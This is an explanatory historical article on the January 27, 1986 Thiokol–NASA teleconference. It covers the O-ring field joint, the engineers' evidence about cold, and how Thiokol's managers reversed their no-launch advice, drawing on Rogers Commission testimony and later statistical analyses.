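# The Morton Thiokol teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch, January 27, 1986

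## What was the call about, and who took part?

On the evening of January 27, 1986, 34 engineers and managers at three sites held a teleconference to decide whether the space shuttle Challenger could safely launch the next morning in freezing weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets in Utah, advised NASA to wait. NASA's booster managers objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred with their line muted, overrode their engineers and recommended launch. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. Eastern time on January 28 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard: Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, Christa McAuliffe and Gregory Jarvis.

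President Reagan appointed an independent panel, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, to investigate. Most people call it the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers. In its *Report to the President* (1986), the commission concluded that hot gas leaking through a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster caused the accident. The Thiokol engineers had spent the evening before the launch worrying about this kind of joint.

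### The joint

A shuttle on the pad consisted of the winged orbiter, a large external fuel tank, and two solid-fuel boosters attached to the tank. Each booster arrived by rail in four segments, which crews stacked at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The segments met at three "field joints", so called because workers closed them at the launch site rather than in the factory. At each joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) at the top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sat in grooves around the joint and pressed against the tang. Putty in the insulation on the inner side kept the flame off the rubber.

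The Rogers Commission explained that the joint relied on the motor's own pressure, as well as the squeeze from assembly, to seal. At ignition, the gas pushed on the putty, which compressed the air in front of it, and the air pushed the primary O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis. The secondary O-ring behind it was meant to do the same if the primary failed.

The pressure that seated the ring also bent the metal. Thiokol's designers had expected the joint to tighten under load. In 1977 they filled a motor case with water, raised it to about one and a half times firing pressure, and found that the tang and clevis moved apart. The gap grew by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary ring, according to Arnold Thompson, the company's supervisor of structures. Engineers called this joint rotation. For the joint that failed on Challenger, the Commission calculated that the gap would have widened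 by about 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 at the secondary. The widening began at ignition, was fastest at 200 to 300 milliseconds, and was nearly complete by 600.

The ring had to move into place before the gap grew too wide to seal, and cold slowed the ring. Rubber that has been squeezed in a groove for weeks springs back quickly when warm and slowly when cold, a property the engineers called resiliency. The Commission's tests showed that at low and even moderate temperatures a ring could not follow the metal by springing back alone, so gas pressure had to push it into place early. Cold could interfere with that too, because a tightly squeezed ring that stays flattened against every wall of its groove leaves the gas little room to get behind it and push.

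The second ring was only a limited backup, because rotation pulled the metal away from it as well. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, explained in an August 1985 letter to NASA, which the Rogers Commission summarized, that the secondary ring would seal if the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Its chances of sealing fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and were slight from 330 to 600.

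Inspectors who took apart recovered boosters checked the O-rings for erosion and blow-by. Erosion meant that hot gas had eaten away part of a ring. This could happen even after a ring had sealed, if a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and struck one spot. Blow-by meant that gas had got past the primary ring, leaving soot or blackened grease between it and the secondary ring. Blow-by was more worrying for anyone concerned about cold, because it showed that the primary ring had been slow to seal. A slow ring could also erode as gas streamed around it, which Boisjoly, the Thiokol seal specialist who argued hardest against the launch, described to the Commission as a race between eroding and sealing. Inspectors had found blow-by on both Flight 51-C, which had the coldest O-rings before Challenger, and the much warmer Flight 61-A.

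NASA already classed the joint among its most critical parts. It rated a part "Criticality 1" if the part's failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew and it had no backup, and "1R" if it had one. The field joint was listed as 1R in November 1980 because it had a secondary ring. After further tests in 1982, managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Huntsville, Alabama, that ran the booster project, concluded that the secondary ring could not be relied on to seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. On December 17, 1982, they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1.

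Lawrence Mulloy, George Hardy and Judson Lovingood, three Marshall managers who took part in the call, told the Commission that even after the joint was reclassified, they still counted on the secondary O-ring except when the parts fit together in the worst possible way. Some Thiokol and Marshall documents kept listing the joint as 1R for years. When people on the call spoke of the secondary O-ring as protection, they were relying on a backup that they could not assume under the official classification.

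### The memo and the task force

Roger Boisjoly had put his fears in writing six months earlier. In June 1985 Thiokol opened a joint at the nozzle end of a booster from Flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had never sealed and that gas had then eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches. That secondary ring was a safer type than the one in the field joints. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a team with full-time staff and the authority to fix the seals. The memo's heading, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, lists Allan McDonald, director of Thiokol's booster motor project, among four people receiving copies.

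In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalls that his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Rogers Commission. The memo is good evidence that he was alarmed before the disaster, but weaker evidence about cold, because he based his argument on how fast the metal moved and did not mention temperature.

Lund announced a seal task force at Thiokol on August 20, though Boisjoly's notebook dates its first official meeting to August 15. By the end of the month, Thiokol had sent NASA 43 possible designs for the field joint. But in October Boisjoly complained that a purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone placed the order, and that the laboratory was still waiting for a piece of test equipment it had needed since mid-September. That month Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system and final assembly,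 opened a report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a fix. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

### Who approved a launch, and who was on the line

NASA cleared each flight through four levels, from the bottom up. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Level III was the project managers at the NASA centers, which for the boosters meant Marshall. Level II was Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston, and Level I was Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight. Challenger passed its formal review on January 15, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of readiness paperwork. A Mission Management Team took over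 48 hours before launch, and senior officials encouraged people to report any new concern up to liftoff.

The people on the evening call came from Marshall (Level III) and Thiokol (Level IV). Aldrich and Moore did not take part. Fourteen participants were at Thiokol's Wasatch plant in Utah, 15 at Marshall (two of them Thiokol employees) and five at Kennedy, in an office in a trailer complex across from the building where crews stacked the shuttles. Most of the story involves nine of them.

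| Name | Post | Location that night |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly | Thiokol engineer, member of the seal task force | Utah |
| Arnold Thompson | Thiokol supervisor of rocket motor cases | Utah |
| Robert Lund | Thiokol vice president, engineering | Utah |
| Joe Kilminster | Thiokol vice president, space booster programs | Utah |
| Jerald Mason | Thiokol senior vice president, head of Wasatch operations | Utah |
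| Allan McDonald | Thiokol director of the solid rocket motor project | Kennedy |
| Lawrence Mulloy | Marshall manager of the booster project | Kennedy |
| Stanley Reinartz | Marshall manager of shuttle projects, Mulloy's superior | Kennedy |
| George Hardy | Marshall deputy director of science and engineering | Marshall |

McDonald was in Florida largely because he and his supervisor, Kilminster, took turns attending launches, and Kilminster had gone to the previous one. Hardy's history with the joint went back to at least 1979, when he ran the booster project and received a copy of a memo in which Marshall engineers called Thiokol's case for the design "completely unacceptable".

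### January 27, from the scrub to the call

NASA had planned to launch that morning but called it off at 12:36 p.m. because of high crosswinds at the launch site. In the half hour that followed, managers polled the contractors about trying again at 9:38 the next morning, and nobody raised a problem with the boosters.

NASA was the first to ask about the cold. At about 1:00 p.m. Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor for Marshall, asked Thiokol's Boyd Brinton whether the company had any concerns about the low temperatures, given what it had said after Flight 51-C. Brinton telephoned Thompson and others in Utah. An hour later the Mission Management Team discussed a forecast of about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. The team considered the effects on drains, showers and fire-suppression water at the pad, but did not bring up the O-rings.

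Ebeling called Boisjoly and other engineers together in Utah at about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time to discuss the forecast, and they met for an hour. He later told investigators that they were adamant in their concern because the expected temperature was "way below our data base" and below what the company had qualified the motor for. Around 4:00 he reached McDonald, who was at a colleague's house near the Cape, and asked for better temperature figures. The launch operations center expected a low of 22 degrees at about 6:00 a.m. and 26 degrees at launch time.

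McDonald passed the figures to Utah with instructions to involve Lund, prepare charts, and have the engineers name a temperature at which they would launch and give their reasons. He also told Ebeling that this "should be an engineering decision, not a program management decision." When he could not reach Mulloy at his hotel, he called Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, who began arranging a conference call.

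A smaller call came first, at 5:45 p.m., without McDonald or Mulloy. Thiokol explained its worry about the seals and said it thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, took this as a recommendation to delay, while Reinartz took it as raising "some questions and issues" that the right people needed to look into. They agreed to reconvene at 8:15 with more specialists and with the data in front of them.

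Lovingood suggested that William Lucas, the director of Marshall, and James Kingsbury, Hardy's boss, join the call. At about 6:30 he telephoned Reinartz again, said that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and proposed warning Aldrich of a possible delay. At around 7:00 Reinartz and Mulloy went to see Lucas and Kingsbury at their motel and told them about Thiokol's concern and the planned call. Reinartz could not recall passing on the suggestion that they join it, and neither man appears on the list of participants.

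The main call started late because the charts arrived late. Thiokol's engineers had about four hours to prepare them after McDonald's request, and Lund said they were still making charts as they faxed them. McDonald reached Kennedy at about 8:15 and waited roughly half an hour for the first pages, some typed and some handwritten. The discussion began at about 8:45, before the conclusions and recommendations had arrived.

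### What survives of the conversation

The participants spoke by phone and shared pages by fax, without video. Each site could mute its line, so there was probably plenty of talk in each room that the other two never heard, as McDonald told the Rogers Commission at its hearing on February 25, 1986.

The Commission's account mentions no tape of the call. The Commission's staff reconstructed the evening from sworn testimony, interviews and documents, and gave the witnesses a draft chronology to correct. McDonald had notes, but he had written them after the accident. The documents from that night are mainly Thiokol's charts, about 14 by Hardy's count, and the fax recommending launch, which Kilminster signed shortly before midnight.

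Nearly every spoken remark attributed to the call rests on what people remembered weeks or months later, when they knew how the flight had ended and several had reputations to protect. Lovingood and Reinartz could not even agree on whether Thiokol had recommended a delay in the earlier, simpler conversation at 5:45. The charts are more reliable evidence, at least of what the engineers showed NASA.

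## What did the engineers show, and did it justify waiting for warmer weather?

Thiokol's engineers had good evidence that cold slowed the seals, but much weaker evidence for the limit they proposed, a minimum O-ring temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Marshall's managers challenged the limit and found real weaknesses in it. But the evidence about cold was enough to justify a delay, because the engineers expected Challenger's O-rings to be at about 29 degrees, far colder than in any motor the company had flown or fired.

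### Soot on two flights

Boisjoly's case began with joints he had inspected himself. He was at Kennedy in early 1985 when workers took apart the boosters from Flight 51-C, and he photographed the joints and sampled the grease. He told the Rogers Commission that grease blackened "just like coal" lay between the two O-rings along 80 degrees of arc in a joint on one booster and 110 degrees in a joint on the other. Gas had eroded the primary rings in those joints by 0.010 and 0.038 inches. McDonald said the heat had also taken the sheen off secondary O-ring material, although nobody could measure any erosion there.

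The air was 64 degrees when 51-C flew, but the preceding days had been much colder, and Thiokol's heat-transfer specialists calculated that the O-rings were still at 53.

Flight 61-A, nine months later, also had blow-by, and its O-rings were at 75°F. Boisjoly had not inspected those joints, but a younger engineer who had been there described light to dark grey splotches along about 40 degrees of arc, and the two men compared their photographs. The primary rings on 61-A showed no erosion. Boisjoly concluded that the colder seal had let much more gas through, and he said so on the call.

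This comparison covered two flights, with second-hand evidence for one of them. The gas had to pass through a hole in the putty before it could leave soot, so a difference in the holes could have changed the amount. Still, the difference between the flights was stronger evidence because the engineers also had a physical reason to expect it.

### Rubber and milliseconds

After 51-C, Thompson set up bench tests of resiliency. His staff squeezed a short piece of O-ring by about 0.040 inches, close to the squeeze in many real joints, and then pulled the plates of the test machine apart at two inches per minute. At 100 degrees the rubber never lost contact. At 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 it had not regained contact when the staff stopped the test after ten minutes. In a firing motor the metal moved faster, at up to about ten inches per minute by Thompson's estimate, so the bench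 test was less demanding than a real firing.

The results showed clearly that temperature affected the rubber, but they were less useful for telling a safe launch from an unsafe one. The joint finished opening in about 0.6 seconds, so a ring that took 2.4 seconds to recover at room temperature was already too slow. Thiokol had kept flying because it expected gas pressure to seat a ring before the gap had opened far. Another test supported that view. When the staff moved the plates apart by only 0.010 inches at 50 degrees, the rubber stayed in contact. Boisjoly called this result his "comfort zone".

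If cold made a tolerable joint dangerous, it would therefore do so by delaying the primary ring's sealing. Boisjoly made this argument with a chart he had copied unchanged from an August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters. The chart gave the same time windows as Russell's letter of that month and showed the secondary ring as a dependable backup only for the first 170 milliseconds. Boisjoly had estimated the boundaries of these windows himself from a trace of motor pressure over time.

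The delay matters because of where the primary ring starts. Before launch, crews test each joint for leaks by pumping gas between the two O-rings, which pushes the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove. At ignition the ring has to cross 0.020 to 0.030 inches and then press into the gap. Mulloy told the Commission that the ring moves across at 50 to 60 milliseconds, when the pressure reaches about 30 pounds per square inch. That leaves roughly 110 milliseconds before the 170-millisecond mark. If the primary ring fails within that time, the secondary ring still touches metal on both sides and can take over.

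If a cold, stiff ring needs 200 milliseconds to seal, gas is still flowing past it and eroding the rubber a quarter of a second after ignition, when the gap is widening fastest. If the primary ring fails then, the secondary may no longer be touching the metal it has to seal against. Boisjoly ended his next chart with this fear, that a longer "actuation time" would bring the joint to the threshold where the secondary ring could not be pressurized.

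He gave several reasons to expect a delay. Cold made the rubber harder, and he compared pushing it into the gap to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Cold also thickened the grease that the ring had to slide through. It shrank the ring too, but he calculated that a drop from 75 to 25 degrees would reduce the squeeze by only 0.003 inches, which he did not consider important.

Boisjoly could not say how long the delay would be. When people on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data beyond the charts and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, later asked Boisjoly and Thompson whether they had data or analysis on how the joint would perform at 30 degrees, and both said they did not.

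### Why 53 degrees?

Lund presented the conclusions and the recommendation. According to the chart text reproduced in *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly's later account of the call, Thiokol predicted O-ring temperatures of 29 degrees at 9 a.m. and 38 degrees at 2 p.m. It recommended launching only when the O-rings were at 53 degrees or above. Waiting until the afternoon would have warmed the O-rings, but not to that limit. McDonald recalled Cecil Houston saying on the call that morning temperatures in the fifties would return around Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

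Another chart listed the temperatures that Thiokol was relying on. The blow-by column below comes from the conclusions chart and the testimony.

| Motor | Air (°F) | O-rings, calculated (°F) | Blow-by in field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground test DM-4 | 36 | 47 | None |
| Ground test QM-3 | 40 | 48 | None |
| Ground test QM-4 | 48 | 51 | None |
| Ground test DM-2 | 45 | 52 | None |
| Flight 51-C | 64 | 53 | Heavy |
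| Flight 61-A | 78 | 75 | Lighter |
| Challenger, forecast | 26 | 27 to 29 | Unknown |

The 53-degree limit was the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The Commission's report records Lund telling investigators that Thiokol did not know how much lower it could go, and that "we were concerned with the unknown". Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman, found this a peculiar way to set a limit, since engineers normally use their data to work out how far beyond past experience they can safely go. Because the flight at 53 degrees had produced the worst soot, Armstrong suggested that 57 or 62 might have been a better answer. Lund agreed that he would rather have a motor with no damage, and said that there was "no clear dividing line".

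The 53-degree threshold was also open to challenge because four ground-test motors, included in Lund's own charts, had fired with O-rings at 47 to 52 degrees and no blow-by. Fifty-three degrees was the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight, but nobody had shown that the joint became unsafe just below it. Challenger's O-rings, however, would be 24 degrees colder than those on the coldest flight and 18 degrees colder than those in the coldest ground test.

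### Marshall's objections

Mulloy and Hardy's simplest objection was that blow-by had occurred on Flight 61-A at 75 degrees, so cold had not caused it. Lund later added that ten motors had flown without blow-by at temperatures between those of the two sooty flights. He found it hard to believe that the effect of temperature could go from very bad to nothing within a few degrees.

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, replied to Lund that gas reached a ring only if the putty happened to have a hole in it. A flight with no holes in the putty didn't test the seals, so even many clean flights were weak evidence. One leak in warm weather also didn't rule out the possibility that cold made leaks more likely or more severe. Joseph Sutter, a commissioner with a background in aircraft design, thought that blow-by at 75 degrees should have increased the worry, since it suggested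 that the joint was marginal even in good conditions.

Mulloy also had a fair complaint that Thiokol was inconsistent. After 51-C, Thiokol had told him that the next flight might suffer the same erosion and blow-by even in much warmer weather, but that flying was still acceptable. When he asked specifically about low temperature, he heard that the joint would still have enough squeeze. A year later, Thiokol wanted to treat the temperature of 51-C as the minimum for launch.

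Thiokol had also tested O-rings at 30 degrees. It put rings of full thickness but smaller diameter in a rig and pressurized them with cold gas, first argon and then freon, about as fast as a motor would. The engineers saw no leakage at 75 or 30 degrees. Mulloy took this as a sign that a ring would seat at 30 degrees before the joint opened. Boisjoly replies in his account that the rig was a solid block of metal that could not flex as a real joint does. This limits what the test can prove, but the test still has some value because Mulloy was talking about the moments before the metal moves much. Even for those moments, the test differed from a real launch because it used cold gas and rings that had not sat squeezed in their grooves for weeks.

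Marshall's people also cited the ground firing in 36-degree air, which had produced neither erosion nor blow-by. McDonald replied on the call that crews kept the test motors in a building at 70 to 72 degrees until about six hours before firing, so the joints had little time to cool. The table supports him, listing the O-rings at 47 degrees in that test. Workers had also gone inside the test motors to fill holes in the putty, which they did not do for flight motors. The firing therefore gave no support for a launch at 29 degrees.

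Mulloy also cited pressure tests of motor cases that used O-rings made of harder rubber, about as hard as a normal ring would be near 30 degrees. Those rings sealed. He learned only afterwards that engineers had run about 150 such tests. The tests were good evidence that hard rubber could seal, but Boisjoly worried about whether it would seal in time.

Hardy's argument about the secondary ring was the hardest to answer. He accepted that cold might make blow-by last longer, and he regarded the soot on 51-C as evidence of it. But gas that gets past the primary ring goes straight to the secondary, which the leak check has already pushed to the correct side of its groove. Hardy thought the secondary ring would start to seal as soon as blow-by began, while the joint was still nearly closed. Once it held, gas would fill the space between the rings and the flow would stop, which would also limit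 erosion of the primary. Longer blow-by made the crew more likely to depend on the secondary ring, but Hardy did not think it increased the risk of disaster.

Thiokol's own timing chart supported much of Hardy's argument, but the argument depended on a secondary ring at 29 degrees responding as quickly as a warm one. The secondary ring was made of the same rubber as the primary and had spent the same weeks compressed in the same cold. Feynman asked Boisjoly whether a ring in that state might leave a gap as soon as the joint flexed, so that "there is no 170 milliseconds at all". Boisjoly said it was possible. The bench test in which the ring had kept contact was at 50 degrees. Hardy's mechanism was plausible, but neither he nor Boisjoly had a test of a real joint opening in the cold.

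### The flights without damage

The people on the call spent much of their time comparing two flights. In its later report, the Commission first plotted only the flights with some heat damage to their field-joint O-rings and found no obvious pattern between 53 and 75 degrees. A pattern appeared when it added the flights with no damage. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

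Recovery crews lost the boosters from one of those twenty flights at sea, which leaves 23 flights with hardware to inspect. Seven of them had damaged hardware. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is about 1 in 250. That is hard to dismiss as evidence, though it overstates the case a little because anyone calculating it has already seen the pattern.

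Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, turned the pattern into an estimate of risk. They counted how many of the six primary field-joint rings on each flight had erosion or blow-by, and used logistic regression, a standard method for relating the chance of an event to a measured quantity. In their simplest model, with *p* the chance of damage to any one ring and *T* the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit,

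log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*.

This gives each ring a 14 percent chance of damage at 60 degrees, 26 percent at 53, and 82 percent at 31. At 31 degrees, the expected number of damaged rings is about five out of six.

Damage to a primary ring would not by itself destroy a shuttle. Dalal and his colleagues therefore combined the probability of that damage with estimates of the chance that gas would get past the damaged ring, erode the secondary ring, and then cause that to fail too. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31 degrees and about 2 percent at 60. Waiting for a 60-degree day would have cut the risk by a factor of about six, but the remaining 2 percent supports Sutter's view that the joint had a serious problem in any weather.

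The flight record shows that damage became more common as the joints got colder, but the 13 percent figure is much less certain. The coldest flight in the data was at 53 degrees, so the model had to extrapolate 22 degrees below that. The statistician Michael Lavine (1991), in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*, pointed out that models that fit the observed flights about equally well can give very different answers at 31 degrees. The flight record therefore cannot settle how dangerous that temperature was.

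### Could the engineers have shown this on the night?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but obscured the evidence for it with bad charts. None of the charts showed the O-ring damage on every flight in order of temperature. Tufte drew a graph that did, and it showed that the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far below that of any previous flight. He argued that nobody who saw this graph would have risked the launch.

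In one reply, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Wade Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues objected that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and had used data that the engineers did not have. The first objection matters because the two temperatures can be far apart. On 51-C the O-rings were 11 degrees colder than the air, and in the coldest ground test they were 11 degrees warmer. Mixing them makes little difference to Challenger's position on the graph, because its forecast air and O-ring temperatures were within three degrees of each other.

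The second objection is stronger. The chart of O-ring temperatures covered only two earlier flights, and the engineers would have had to calculate any others that evening. Tufte's graph also depends on combining erosion with blow-by. The engineers had reason to separate the two, because they were worried about a ring sealing too late, and erosion alone was not a sign of that. Boisjoly told the Commission that the erosion data looked "just totally random", including when he compared it with temperature. Even with more time, he might not have thought to draw the graph.

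Tufte is nevertheless right that the engineers left out relevant flights. They discussed only blow-by, which reduced the flight record to one cold case and one warm case and made it easy for Mulloy to call the evidence inconclusive. Including the flights at 57, 58 and 63 degrees, which had erosion but no blow-by, would have made his position much harder to defend.

The engineers had enough evidence to justify waiting. They had shown that cold rubber responds more slowly, explained how a slow response could make both seals fail, and described heavy soot on the coldest flight. Marshall's opposing evidence came from tests that left out the parts of the problem that worried the engineers most. When Ride asked Mulloy whether he thought he had the data to show that the joint was safe at these temperatures, he answered, "No." Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in Utah, told the Commission that waiting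 a day would not have produced any more information. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, replied, "You would have gained temperature," and Mason agreed.

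## How did Thiokol's advice change from no to yes?

Thiokol's managers reversed the company's advice in about half an hour, without any new measurements. They decided that a badly eroded O-ring could still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Neither point addressed the engineers' fear that a cold ring would seal too late. The witnesses agree on most of what happened, but not on how hard NASA's managers pushed Thiokol.

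### NASA's reaction

After Lund recommended waiting for 53 degrees, Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, because Kilminster normally gave him the company's position. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued for about five minutes that the data did not support Thiokol's conclusion. Russell, who was listening in Utah and agreed with the 53-degree limit, told the Rogers Commission that he found this "a very logical presentation".

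Reinartz asked Hardy for his view. McDonald, Boisjoly and Mason all remembered Hardy saying that he was "appalled" at the recommendation. In testimony reprinted in the Commission's report, Hardy said that his words were "somewhat appalled" and that he was referring to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. All three Thiokol men also remembered him saying that he would not go against the company's advice.

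Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation against launching. Mason told the Commission that he understood this. Lund was less sure, because he had already said no and NASA had not accepted it.

Reinartz objected that a limit of 53 degrees did not fit the motor's qualified range, which he thought was 40 to 90. His criticism of the limit was fair, but that range was a stronger argument against launching with O-rings at 29. McDonald made this point to Mulloy at Kennedy while the line was muted. Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which forecasters put at 55. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in one night of extreme cold, even if the parts around it did. Lund later agreed that O-rings at 29 degrees would be about ten degrees below the range in which Thiokol had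 qualified the motor.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Mulloy insisted that NASA had not ordered Thiokol to reconsider, and the other testimony mostly supports him. But Lund recalled that Marshall had rejected his reasoning and asked him to consider points he might have missed. Mason said the main trigger was a comment by McDonald about the secondary ring.

### "Next April"

By the time Mulloy testified on February 26, the press had quoted him as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that the quotation was out of context, though he might have used some of those words. He said he had meant that NASA had no launch commit criterion for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. With a 53-degree limit, he said, "we may not be able to launch until next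 April."

Mulloy could not remember whether he said this during the caucus or after it. He believed only the people in the room at Kennedy heard it, in which case it could not have influenced the managers in Utah.

McDonald, who was in that room, recalled a similar complaint but no mention of April. In his account, before the caucus, Mulloy asked when they would ever fly with such a limit and objected to setting launch criteria the night before a launch. Russell, in Utah, listed "how long do we have to wait, April?" among the comments that had made him feel pressure. His testimony is the best evidence that the remark went over the phone line, but he gave it four weeks later, when the phrase was probably already in print. Mason did not dispute the remark when the Commission's staff asked how it had affected him, but they had supplied the wording in their question.

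Mulloy very probably said something close to the famous line, and the people in Utah probably heard at least the complaint behind it. The complaint had some merit, because a limit adopted for Challenger would have affected other winter launches too. McDonald recalled someone asking how the shuttle could ever fly 24 times a year from Vandenberg, the Air Force base in California, where early mornings were often about 53 degrees. But Mulloy admitted he had not worked out the long-term effect. For Challenger, the forecast suggested a wait of about two days. The existing launch criteria already set a minimum air temperature of 31 degrees, five degrees above the forecast Thiokol was judging.

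### Half an hour in Utah

The caucus began at about 10:30 p.m. Eastern time. About ten engineers took part, along with four managers: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Cal Wiggins, the vice president in charge of Thiokol's space division. Boisjoly's account is somewhat more credible because he drew on notes he had written that night, before anyone knew how the flight would end.

Boisjoly told the Commission that Mason opened by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson left his place down the table, sat between two of the managers, put a pad of paper in front of them and sketched the joint again. He stopped when he realized he was not getting through. Boisjoly then brought up the photographs of the soot on Flights 51-C and 61-A, argued once more that the colder flight, 51-C, had fared much worse, and then gave up too.

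Mason said they were going over the same ground and it was time to decide. Russell, who had spoken only once, also thought they were repeating themselves. Mason then polled only the other managers. He told the Commission he had already heard the engineers and knew the group would not be unanimous.

It is hard to say how many engineers opposed the launch by then. Boisjoly said none of them ever spoke in favor of it. Mason agreed that none had announced a change of mind, but he believed he knew the quieter ones well enough to judge their feelings. He counted two as supportive, including Boisjoly's supervisor, Jack Kapp, whom he considered as knowledgeable about the joint as Boisjoly or Thompson. He thought Russell was neutral.

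Russell said he was among those who felt strongly about the 53-degree limit. He remembered wondering whether he would have the courage to say no if Mason asked him. Mason had therefore misread at least one of the people who stayed quiet, and he could have found out by asking. But Russell also said he had seen the launch as riskier, not as dangerous, so not everyone who stayed quiet expected a disaster.

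According to Boisjoly, Mason told Lund during this final review to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then joined the other three in supporting the launch.

Mason did not deny the remark. He said Thiokol could not calculate how long a cold ring would take to move, so the decision needed "a judgment, rather than a precise engineering calculation". Rogers asked whether he had been pressing a subordinate to change his mind. "Well, I hope not," Mason said, "but it could be interpreted that way."

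Mason was right that somebody had to use judgment, but Lund had already done so earlier in the evening, when he looked at the same incomplete data as an engineer and recommended waiting. The question was still whether a rubber ring would move in time. If, as Mason said, nobody in the caucus discussed the schedule, it is hard to see what Lund could learn about the ring by thinking as a manager.

### Who had to prove what?

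Lund explained his change of mind differently. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that its motor was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we got ourselves in the thought process" of trying to prove to Marshall that the motor would fail. Thiokol could not prove it, and he did not notice the switch until several days later.

McDonald had noticed the same thing. Marshall's reviewers had often questioned him closely about minor flaws, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing, and he thought they were right to do so. Now they were questioning a reason to delay the launch. Boisjoly and Russell described the same reversal, and Russell recalled mentioning it to his wife that night. Kilminster disagreed, saying that NASA had only asked Thiokol to look at the data again.

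Mulloy also denied it. He told the Commission that he tested any conclusion his contractors drew, and that he would have questioned a recommendation to launch on weak data too. At about 11:00 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line, conceded that the temperature data were inconclusive, and recommended launch. Reinartz asked for comments, and Mulloy recalled none. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. The testimony about those last minutes counts against Mulloy's claim, because it doesn't describe anyone at Marshall questioning the new reasoning the way he had questioned Lund's.

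The engineers could not have met the standard Lund described. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints held in the same cold. If Boisjoly had claimed to have proved that the joints would fail, he would have been wrong about five of them. He could show at most that the risk had become too high.

The next morning, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, warned NASA that it could not predict the effect of ice on the launch pad. The Commission found this advice ambiguous, and the ice did not cause the accident. But its report also criticized NASA for appearing to ask Rockwell to prove that the launch was unsafe. More senior NASA managers handled that discussion, so Mulloy's manner cannot fully explain Thiokol's reversal.

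### Kilminster's fax

Kilminster read his reasons from a notepad, then signed a one-page version and faxed it to Kennedy and Marshall. The table paraphrases the fax's statements in order.

| Statement in the fax | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| The O-rings will be 20 degrees colder than on 51-C | Too low: the forecast of 29 degrees was 24 below 53 |
| Temperature data are not conclusive for predicting blow-by | True, but no evidence of safety |
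| Colder rings will be harder | True |
| Harder rings will take longer to seat | True, and the core of the engineers' case |
| More gas may pass the primary ring than on 51-C | True, and a reason for concern |
| Rings have sealed with three times the erosion seen on 51-C | True in a test rig, but does not address the delay |
| If the primary ring does not seat, the secondary will | Unproven at 29 degrees |
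| Pressure will reach the secondary ring before the metal parts rotate | True only if the gas gets past the primary early enough |
| The leak check leaves the secondary ring in position to seal | True at any temperature |
| Launch should proceed, and the motor will not differ significantly from 51-C's | Conflicts with the statements about cold, delay and gas |

Much of this was the engineers' own argument. Rogers asked several witnesses how inconclusive data could have turned a no into a yes, and Mason gave the best answer. He said Thiokol could not tell how much the cold mattered, so the managers assumed it would slow the primary ring and asked what would happen then. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it made the recommendation depend entirely on the erosion margin and the secondary ring.

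The comparison with 51-C, the flight with the worst soot, was also strange reassurance, because Thiokol accepted in its fax that even more gas might get past the O-ring this time.

The fax also gave no minimum temperature. Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, asked Mason what would have happened if the O-rings had turned out colder than forecast. Mason said Thiokol had considered only the 29-degree case and had not looked for a threshold. Marshall, which had attacked the 53-degree limit as arbitrary, accepted a recommendation with no limit. Yet Lund agreed that Thiokol would have refused to launch at 9 or 10 degrees.

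### Three times the erosion

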